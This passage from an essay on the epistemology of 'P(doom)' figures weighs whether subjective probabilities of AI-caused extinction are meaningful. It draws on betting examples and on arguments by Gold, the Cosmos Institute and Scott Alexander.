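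A credence in extinction can affect bets that are settled before extinction would happen. Suppose Anna thinks a warning sign has a 0.8 probability of appearing by 2030 if extinction is coming, and 0.2 if it isn't. If her credence in extinction is 0.1, she should give the sign a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and she can make an ordinary bet on it. Her credence in extinction should rise to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, if the sign appears, and fall to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03, if it doesn't. We can't work out her credence from the bet alone, because we also need the 0.8, which concerns what would happen on the way to extinction. But if her credence were 0.9 and her other opinions were the same, she would give the sign a probability of 0.74, so the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 would affect bets she could collect on.

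### Whether P(doom) figures mean anything

Hubinger's figure provoked an argument about whether anyone should publish such numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage from an alignment researcher sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting it. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own figure is between 10% and 20%, calls such estimates "a wild guess", according to Axios.

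Gold questions the evidence for the number, not its meaning. He says these figures are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment". If so, we learn something about Hubinger from "more than 10%", even if he has no good grounds for it. Gold may still be right that listeners will misunderstand it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the public's reaction to how people would react if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Inside a laboratory, it adds, the figure can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty".

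Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a stronger objection. It contrasts P(doom) with John Graunt's 1662 estimate, based on parish records, that about 36 in every 100 London children died before age six. Anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. Extinction by AI has no class of similar events, no market in which bad estimates lose money and no settlement date. One person can say 95% and another 50% without either being inconsistent, and the essay concludes that no observation could show which of them is right. It also compares AI researchers, whose estimates range from 0% to 99%, to cardiologists who look at the same scans and can't agree whether a patient's risk of heart failure is 0.1% or 99%.

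The cardiologists' disagreement would show that at least one of them was badly wrong, but not that their numbers were meaningless, since they couldn't disagree unless the numbers meant something. The claim about observation is also a little too strong. If humanity is still here at the end of the period, the first person will have given a probability of 0.05 to what happened and the second 0.50, which counts against the first. For figures near 10%, though, the objection is almost right. Someone certain of survival to 2036 would have given it only about 1.1 times the probability that someone who put extinction at 10% did, and if humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to count that in the pessimists' favor.

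The blogger Scott Alexander defended such probabilities before the US election of 2024, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He points out that it is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far less likely. A percentage expresses such judgments more precisely than words do, and it doesn't have to show how much the person knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you suspect is biased without knowing which way. A figure of 10% can therefore be exact even if the person's evidence is very poor.

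Alexander also appeals to the record of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters. When they give events a probability of 17%, about 17% of those events happen, and a business that relied on their figures would do better than one that picked numbers at random. If someone insists that such a figure isn't really a probability, he is willing to call it a "shmrobability" instead. His own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

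The Cosmos Institute essay replies that Samotsvety's record describes their forecasts taken together, and that success at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to an unprecedented event. The tournament results support this. But a good record is evidence that a person's credences are accurate, and a person can have credences that are wildly inaccurate. Alexander's point about language is therefore more useful here than his point about Samotsvety. A person can be more confident in extinction by AI than in one unlikely event and less confident than in another, and a number can express this even if the person has no track record and makes no bet.

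On this view, credence is about as definite as the state of mind behind it, whether we take that state as primitive or identify it by its function. This makes indeterminate counterfactuals less of a threat. Rieger explains that Quine distrusted counterfactuals but would still call a glass fragile if it would break when struck, because he took fragility to be a physical structure that the counterfactual merely helps us pick out. A question about hypothetical bets can likewise draw attention to Anna's confidence even if there is no fact about what she would do if aliens offered her a ticket. But her confidence need not be precise. The second decimal place of a P(doom) figure probably means nothing for most people, and even the first may mean nothing for the graduates whose answers differed by a factor of 600,000.

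The Cosmos Institute essay argues that if P(doom) is a rough guide, people should stop multiplying it by the value of humanity's future, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for one. This is a good argument against calculations whose result changes when 0.02 becomes 0.25, but it is weaker when every number in a person's range supports the same decision. The essay recommends that governments manage without a number, by funding a variety of approaches and starting with cheap, reversible measures. But governments still have to decide which dangers deserve such measures. When they fund research on the dangers of AI rather than those of some other technology, they rely on a comparison like Alexander's, that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is.
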